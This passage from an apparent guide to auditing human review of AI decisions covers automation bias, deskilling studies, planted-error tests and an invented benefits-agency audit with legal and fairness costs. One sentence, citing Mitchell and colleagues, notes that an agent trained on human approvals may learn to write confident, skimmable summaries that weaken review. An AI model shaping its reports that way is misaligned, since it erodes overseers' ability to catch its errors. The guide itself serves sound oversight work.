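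Another option is to display how confident the AI is. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing confidence helped people match their reliance to the AI's correctness. In Buçinca's experiment, however, people who saw a warning when the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only its explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to compute reliably for language models than for earlier predictive systems. The auditor should check the confidence figures before anyone sees them. If only 75 of 100 recommendations marked "90% confident" are right, the display will encourage over-reliance. It is safer to show the measured error rate for that type of claim.

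Reviewers can also train on cases the AI is known to have got wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regular exposure to planted errors, citing research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts lost vigilance because the automation was reliably right, and recovered it when reliability varied. But in a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions still misled physicians despite their training. Training on the organisation's own errors, with the evidence that would have revealed each one, seems more promising than a general lecture on automation bias. The retest must use different cases from the training.

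### Weak understanding

If the screen doesn't show a fact that reviewers need, the organisation has to add it. An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. An insurer could show the photographed ticket beside the travel dates in the AI's summary, so that reviewers can compare them quickly. For an agent's work, the screen could show the payment system's record next to the agent's report.

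Adding information can also make the important fact harder to find. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a useful design for testing this. It assigns 80 volunteers to four approval screens, two of which contain the same facts. One lists the facts in time order, and the other links them to the consequences of approving. An insurer can repeat that comparison with its own handlers and planted errors. If the handlers catch more errors on the second screen, the old layout was at fault, since both screens contain the same facts.

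Reviewers also need to understand their role. Participants in workshops by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear description of their task, insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. These are preferences, not measured effects, but they are easy to meet. A weekly half-hour in which handlers compare the errors they found would help with at least two of them, insight into the AI and contact with other overseers.

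### Missing authority

When a reviewer recognises errors but rarely overrides the AI, the organisation should look at what happens to people who do override it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), describes a clinician who imagines having to defend wrongly overruling an AI. Agreeing with the AI could seem less risky.

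If overriding takes 12 minutes longer than accepting because of a form, the insurer can cut the form to one sentence and have the software record which documents the handler opened. It can also ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances, so that accepting isn't always easier. Managers should stop ranking handlers by claims closed, and promise in writing not to punish an override made in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues would also not give the job of overseer to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is accepted.

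The evidence for these changes comes mostly from failures. Poland's job centres and Australia's Robodebt scheme show what bad incentives can do, but not how many more errors people catch once incentives improve. A target for overrides would be a mistake, because a handler can meet it by rejecting correct outputs. Mitchell and colleagues describe tracking each person's review times as workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

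### Fading skill

The most cited evidence that people lose skill by working with AI is an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues in four Polish endoscopy centres. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience.

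Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

Something other than fading skill could explain the drop. The two groups of patients differed, and although the researchers adjusted for some differences, Zhou thinks others probably remain. The study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether chance alone determined who was examined without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also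 doubts that experts could lose a skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and two co-authors call their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study, which appears alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment.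 Some of these seven did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in that group.

Both studies may be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would help little in a sudden outage, because reviewers would have to take over while still used to the AI's help.

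Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Neither colonoscopy study tested practice as a remedy. Switching the AI off during routine colonoscopies may also lead doctors to miss more adenomas, since a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, cited by Zhou, found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Where the AI helps that much, it is better to practise on simulated or past cases. An insurer could give each handler 20 settled claims a month to decide without the AI, and compare the results over time.

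### Lowering and raising the AI's autonomy

If a wrong output could do serious harm and reviewers can't catch or reverse it in time, the organisation should lower the AI's autonomy. It can do this immediately, while it tries other remedies. In the sample of travel claims, the AI got 20% of those with photographed receipts wrong. Until handlers can reliably catch those errors, the insurer could limit the AI to collecting the documents and have a handler decide.

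Raising autonomy makes sense when the AI's measured reliability meets the target, people can notice and undo its mistakes, and review adds little. For claims with digital receipts, the upper end of the interval for the AI's error rate was 2.8%, below the insurer's 4% limit. The insurer could let the AI pay small claims of this kind alone and check a random sample every week. It should keep people in charge of refusals, because the AI's wrong refusals cost far more than its wrong payments.

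One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expects to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. That confidence should come from independently checked outputs, not a long run of approvals. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so their approvals may have reflected fatigue rather than trust. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train an agent on such approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make review even weaker.

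### When to stop calling it human review

If reviewers open only 2% of the files, have no time to read them, or can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, the organisation should stop telling people that a human reviews their case. It has to treat the decisions as automated, at least until a retest shows that review works.

Relabelling decisions as fully automated doesn't make them lawful. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR allows a machine alone to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. UK safeguards include telling people about such decisions and giving them similar rights. An organisation that can't meet these conditions has to restore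 real human review or stop making the decisions this way.

The person who reviews a challenge to the AI's decision needs testing too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and they anchored on it. Someone who reconsiders a refused claim should therefore reach a view before seeing what the AI decided.

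### Retesting

A remedy has worked if reviewers stop more errors without spoiling too many correct outputs. The override rate can't show this. Suppose an AI gets 300 of 10,000 claims wrong, and the insurer tries two remedies on comparable teams.

| | Overrides | Errors caught | Right outputs overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 314 | 120 | 194 | 374 |
| After a warning to be more sceptical | 601 | 135 | 466 | 631 |
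| After a new screen | 322 | 225 | 97 | 172 |

A manager who looked only at the override rate would keep the warning and drop the new screen. But the warning made decisions worse while nearly doubling the number of overrides, and the screen cut wrong decisions by more than half while hardly changing that number.

The retest should use the same scoring rules as the first test, with new planted errors of the same types and difficulty. It needs enough errors to show the improvement the insurer hopes for. A rise in the detection rate from 40% to 75% is obvious with 100 errors in each test. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 60% to 70%, the auditor needs about 350 errors in each test.

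Where possible, a random half of the reviewers should get the remedy first. If the insurer gives it only to the teams with the worst scores, some will improve even if the remedy does nothing, because part of their bad result was bad luck. A comparison group also helps the insurer avoid mistaking the effects of changes in the claims or the software for effects of the remedy. If several remedies start together, the retest can show whether they work as a package, but not which of them helped.

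The auditor should next measure outcomes by counting the wrong refusals that reached customers, the money lost and the days of delay. The auditor should also measure the AI's error rate again. If wrong payments fell because a software update made the AI more accurate, customers may be better off, but the reviewers should not get credit for the drop.

A fix needs more than one retest, because a new screen or prompt can lose its effect as people get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rates rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of three agents. The similar rises suggest that the reviewers had changed, though all three agents may have improved. An insurer could retest after a month, again after six months, and whenever the AI, the screen or the workload changes.

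The insurer should also decide beforehand how it will respond to a failure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If a whole team fails, the insurer should change how it uses the AI. For example, if handlers still miss most errors on photographed receipts after two remedies, the insurer should stop letting the AI make those decisions.

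## One audit worked through with numbers

This example is invented. A British benefits agency uses an AI system that reads each claim and recommends an award or a refusal. The agency handles 10,000 claims a month. Six caseworkers see the recommendation, a short summary and the claimant's documents, and then decide. The agency tells the public that a caseworker decides every claim.

Before opening any logs, the auditor and the agency agreed what would count as a pass:

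- Caseworkers have time to check every claim properly, and they open the documents in at least 95% of claims.
- They check more closely where the AI is wrong more often.
- They catch at least 70% of planted errors, and their corrections reach the claimant.

### What the auditor measured

The auditor timed experienced caseworkers with no queue. A proper check took six minutes on average, so 10,000 claims need 1,000 hours a month. The six caseworkers have 100 hours each, or 600 in all, which leaves 3.6 minutes for each claim.

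Experts then decided 400 randomly chosen claims without seeing what the AI or the caseworker had concluded. The AI was wrong on 40 of them, or 10% (95% interval 7.4% to 13.3%), which suggests about 1,000 wrong recommendations a month. Sixteen of the 40 would have refused someone who was entitled to the money, and the other 24 would have paid too much.

Over two months, the auditor also put 200 planted errors into the queue. Caseworkers caught 50, or 25% (19.5% to 31.4%).

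In an ordinary month, caseworkers overrode 300 real recommendations. Experts decided those claims afresh, mixed with accepted ones so that they couldn't tell which were which. They found that 250 of the overrides were right and 50 were wrong. With about 9,000 correct recommendations a month, the false override rate is 50 ÷ 9,000, or roughly 0.6%. These figures should reproduce the override rate in the log, and they do:

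10% × 25% + 90% × 0.56% = 2.5% + 0.5% = 3%.

The match suggests that caseworkers were about as careful in the test as in ordinary work, but the check is imprecise. The AI may make between 740 and 1,330 errors a month, so the 250 correct overrides could be 19% to 34% of them.

Caseworkers therefore miss about 750 errors a month, with a plausible range of 490 to 1,080. If they catch both kinds of error equally often, about 300 of the 750 are wrong refusals. With the 50 mistaken overrides, the total is about 800 wrong decisions a month, compared with 1,000 if the agency had followed every AI recommendation.

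### Why caseworkers miss so many errors

The detection and false override rates give a *d'* of about 1.9 and a *c* of about 1.6. The caseworkers can tell wrong recommendations from right ones fairly well, but they seem very reluctant to override. Even if a false override did as much harm as a missed error, the best *c* would be about 1.2, and it would be lower still if missed errors did more harm, as wrong refusals surely do.

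Unopened documents explain much of this. According to the log, caseworkers opened the claimant's documents in only half of all claims. In the test, they opened them for 100 of the 200 planted errors and caught 50 of those. They caught none of the other 100, where they hadn't opened the documents.

On the claims the reviewers did read, their *d'* was about 2.3 and their *c* about 1.1, so some reluctance to override remains. In the debrief, they recalled noticing something odd in 20 of the 50 errors they had read and let through. They said that overriding the AI required a long form and that the queue was growing. Such memories are unreliable, but shortening the form is easy enough to try anyway.

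The agency should therefore give caseworkers more time first, then change the form. A course on spotting errors would help less, because it would mostly cover errors in documents that caseworkers never open.

### The three findings

To assess trust, the auditor asked each caseworker how many of 100 recommendations the AI gets right. The average answer was 97, while the measured figure was 90. She also gave every claim a simple risk score, based on factors such as recent changes in income, which caseworkers don't see. In the expert sample, the 120 claims with the highest scores contained 28 of the 40 errors, an error rate of 23%. The other 280 had an error rate of 4%. Caseworkers opened the documents about equally often in both groups, for 52% of the high-scoring claims and 49% of the others.

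Finally, she had caseworkers correct 20 known errors in a test copy of the system. All 20 corrections reached the payment record and the claimant's letter.

| Question | Finding | Strongest evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does oversight fit the AI's autonomy? | No. The AI in effect decides the half of claims whose documents nobody opens, and the agency has 600 of the 1,000 hours it needs | Log, and timed checks | High |
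| Does trust fit the AI's reliability? | No. Caseworkers overestimate the AI, and check no more closely where it is weak | Log and interviews | Moderate |
| Can reviewers catch and reverse errors? | They can reverse errors but catch only about a quarter | Controlled tests | High |

Confidence in the first finding is high because the shortage of hours is enough to establish it. Confidence in the second is only moderate because nobody recorded what caseworkers would have decided before showing them the recommendation.

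### Why the findings shouldn't become one score

The agency's director might want a single figure for the board. Averaging the share of needed hours that the agency has (60%), the detection rate (25%) and the share of corrections that went through (100%) would give a score of 62%. Suppose the agency then found the missing 400 hours, but caseworkers grew complacent and their detection rate fell to 5%. The score would rise to 68%, so the board would see an improvement even though caseworkers were catching a fifth as many errors as before.

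*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that different weights wouldn't solve this. Let *w* be the weight of the most important measure. System A gets zero on that measure and full marks on the rest, so it scores 1 − *w*. System B gets the same mark on every measure, slightly below 1 − *w*. A scores higher overall, although B is better on the most important measure. For example, if *w* is a half, A scores 50%, while a B with 40% on every measure scores 40%. Such a pair exists as long as the other measures have any weight.

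Averaging also assumes that the components can be traded against each other. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on tests of general AI ability, separates two questions that averaging leaves unanswered: whether a gain of a given size means the same thing on each component, and whether a gain on one may offset a failure on another. Its example is a legal assistant whose high marks for arithmetic don't make up for a citation that can't be traced to a source. In the benefits agency, ten points on the first measure are 100 hours of staff time and ten points on the second are 100 wrong decisions. There is no obvious way to convert one into the other, and a working override button doesn't help someone whose wrong refusal went unnoticed.

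*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a gate, which counts an AI agent's result on a task as trusted only if it passes every check. It reports the checks separately because different failures need different responses. The failures in this audit do too, since whoever sets the budget would need to address the missing hours and whoever runs the software would need to address the form.

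A good composite score can also hide failures for particular users or communities, as *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) warns. For example, an agency could pass on average even if its caseworkers missed most errors in claims written in poor English.

Scores are still useful for ranking, since an agency with 40 use cases needs some way to decide where to start. The source of the proof would allow this for systems that have already met every minimum. For use cases that fail, a count of the harm is more informative than an average of marks. From a count such as "about 300 people a month wrongly refused", the board can judge how urgent the problem is and compare it with the same count from another use case.

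### A remedy that needs no extra staff

A proper check takes six minutes on average, but about 12 minutes for each of the 3,000 claims with the highest risk scores and about 3.4 for each of the other 7,000. The agency could therefore spend all 600 hours on the riskiest 3,000 claims and let the AI decide the rest.

If the expert sample is representative, those 3,000 claims contain 700 of the month's 1,000 errors. In a pilot, caseworkers who took 12 minutes caught 70 of 100 new planted errors. At that rate they would catch 490 of the 700 and miss 210. Together with the 300 errors in the claims that nobody checks, 510 errors would remain, about a third fewer than the present 750.

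The improvement is fairly robust. In the pilot, the interval for the share of errors caught in the riskiest claims runs from 60% to 78%, which would leave between about 450 and 580 errors. The plan would do worse than present practice only if caseworkers caught fewer than 36% of the errors in those claims. More careful review might also produce more mistaken overrides, but these would have to rise from 50 to 290 a month to cancel the gain. The risk score is the least certain part of the estimate, because it was tested on only 40 errors, 28 of them in the riskiest claims. The true share of errors in those claims could be as low as 55%, so the auditor should check it on a fresh sample.

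Even so, the plan would fail the agency's test, because it would stop only 49% of all errors. It also makes no distinction between refusing someone and overpaying them. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 2,000 claims a month and is wrong about 400 of them, 250 of which are among the riskiest 3,000 claims. The table compares the plan with two others, assuming that careful review always catches 70% of errors and that the riskiest 1,000 awards contain 250 errors.

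| Plan | Hours a month | Errors left | Wrong refusals left | Claims nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 600 | 750 | 300 | About 5,000 |
| Check the riskiest 3,000 claims | 600 | 510 | 225 | 7,000 |
| Check all 2,000 refusals and the riskiest 1,000 awards | 600 | 545 | 120 | 7,000, all awards |
| Check every claim | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | None |

Checking every refusal takes as many hours as checking the riskiest claims. It leaves 35 more errors overall, but 105 fewer people are wrongly refused. That seems a good trade, although overpayments also do harm if the agency later demands the money back. Checking every claim would take four more caseworkers.

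### The legal cost

According to the ICO, approving or refusing a benefit is a decision with legal effect under British data protection law. The 7,000 unchecked decisions would therefore be automated decisions, with the legal duties that follow, even if all of them were awards. A caseworker who never opens the documents can hardly be taking the relevant data into account, so about 5,000 decisions a month are probably automated already, although the agency tells the public they are not.

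The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes what the agency would owe each of those claimants. The agency must explain the particular decision, including the factors that contributed to it, and a general privacy notice isn't enough. If the claimant asks for a human review or contests the decision, the agency has to act within one month, or within three if the request is complex and it tells her in time about the delay.

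The plan doesn't provide time for these duties. If 3% of the 7,000 claimants ask for a person and each request takes half an hour, the agency needs another 105 hours a month, or roughly one more caseworker.

Claims that involve health are harder still. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) says that the stricter conditions apply even if a decision uses only a little sensitive data, or data that the system has inferred. Without the claimant's explicit consent, the agency would need a recognised reason of substantial public interest, and the decision would have to be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when someone needs the money for rent. The agency may be able to show legal authority, but having a caseworker check every claim that involves health would be simpler.

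Automated decisions must comply with equality law and administrative law as well as data protection law, according to LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026). South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of a social grant unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed. The large Dutch fine against Uber, also under appeal, arose from complaints by 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board. A few hundred wrongly refused claimants a month could easily produce as many complaints.

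None of this rules out automation. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already uses automated decisions in some areas. According to a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Western, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*), the department tells claimants when an automated decision may have been made and how to ask for a human review.

### The fairness cost

A risk score also determines whose claims get attention, and it may do so unfairly. The DWP uses a machine-learning system to pick benefit claims for fraud checks. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department's internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". A disparity alone doesn't prove unfairness, because errors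 or fraud may be more common in one group. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports stronger evidence from the department's own assessment, which found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct.

A longer check can harm claimants by delaying their payments. North Tyneside council used a tool that wrongly marked low-risk benefit claims as high-risk, which delayed people's payments, and the council later dropped it, according to The Week's *Councils use algorithms to decide welfare claims*. In the invented agency, the AI would have been right about 2,300 of the 3,000 claims picked for a longer check, and those claimants might wait longer for their money.

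Claimants can also be harmed when their claims aren't picked, because the AI's errors then stand. Suppose 1,000 of the month's claims come from disabled people and the AI gets 150 of them wrong. The risk score picks 300 of these claims, including 75 that the AI got wrong.

| Claimants | Claims | AI errors | Errors left now | Errors left under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 1,000 | 150 | 113 (11.3%) | 98 (9.8%) |
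| Others | 9,000 | 850 | 637 (7.1%) | 412 (4.6%) |

Both groups would be better off, but the error rate for disabled claimants would go from 1.6 times that of other claimants to 2.1 times. An auditor would miss this if she looked only at the total, or if the agency didn't record who is disabled. The DWP has fully measured its model's potential for discrimination only by age, partly because it lacks data on other characteristics.

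Having a caseworker check every claim that involves health would help with both the legal problem and this one, but it could take up to a third of the 3,000 checks. These tradeoffs give the agency good reason to hire the four caseworkers. Until they start, it should check every refusal and every claim that involves health, then use the remaining time on the riskiest awards.

### A one-page report

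The ICO expects organisations to report test results to senior management, who may read only one page. For this audit, that page could look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | AI recommends award or refusal on 10,000 benefit claims a month (software version, settings and test dates) |
| Autonomy | Declared: a caseworker decides every claim. Real: nobody opens the documents in half of them |
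| Result | Fails on all three questions (one sentence for each, with its evidence and confidence, and no overall score) |
| Harm | About 750 missed errors a month (range 490 to 1,080), of which about 300 are wrong refusals |
| What works | All 20 test corrections reached the claimant's letter |
| Not tested | What caseworkers would decide without the AI, and whether they miss more errors for some groups |
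| Next audit | In 12 months, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The list of actions comes below it. Each action has one named owner with the power to carry it out, and a result that someone else can check.

| Action | Owner | Deadline | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop telling the public that a caseworker decides every claim | Data protection officer | 2 weeks | Corrected website and letters |
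| Check every refusal and every claim involving health before a decision goes out | Head of claims | 1 month | Log shows documents opened in at least 95% of them |
| Give claimants in the unchecked route the legal safeguards, or suspend that route | Data protection officer | 1 month | A test request gets a proper answer in time |
| Cut the override form to one sentence | Software manager | 6 weeks | Timed overrides |
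| Fund four more caseworkers | Director | 3 months | 1,000 review hours in the rota |
| Retest with 200 new planted errors | Auditor | 6 months | Detection and false override rates, with intervals |

The owners are at different distances from the work, matching the layers of oversight Gaube and colleagues describe. The head of claims can change what happens to today's claims, the software manager can change the system, and the data protection officer enforces the law. If the director refuses to fund the caseworkers, the report should record that decision and the errors the agency has chosen to accept.

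### Triggers for a new audit

A yearly audit is too slow if the AI or the work changes in the meantime. The agency can set its triggers when it signs the report:

- The supplier changes the model, or the agency changes its instructions or the documents it reads.
- Experts find 30 or more errors in a monthly blind sample of 200 claims. With a true error rate of 10%, this would happen by chance in only about 2% of months.
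- The override rate falls below 2% or rises above 5%.
- The review hours needed exceed the hours available, because claims have increased or staff have left.
- The share of challenged decisions that the agency ends up changing rises by half. The ICO notes that frequent changes after a challenge may point to a fault in the system.
- A wrong decision causes serious harm, such as an eviction.
- The law changes, or the ICO replaces its draft guidance with a final version.

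After some triggers, the agency should return to manual review during the audit. The ICO suggests agreeing how long this should last, so that developers have time to fix the fault. The agency also needs to check beforehand that it would have enough staff. If deciding a claim without the AI takes 20 minutes, 600 hours a month cover only 1,800 claims, so the agency would need staff from other teams or a rule about which claimants can't wait.
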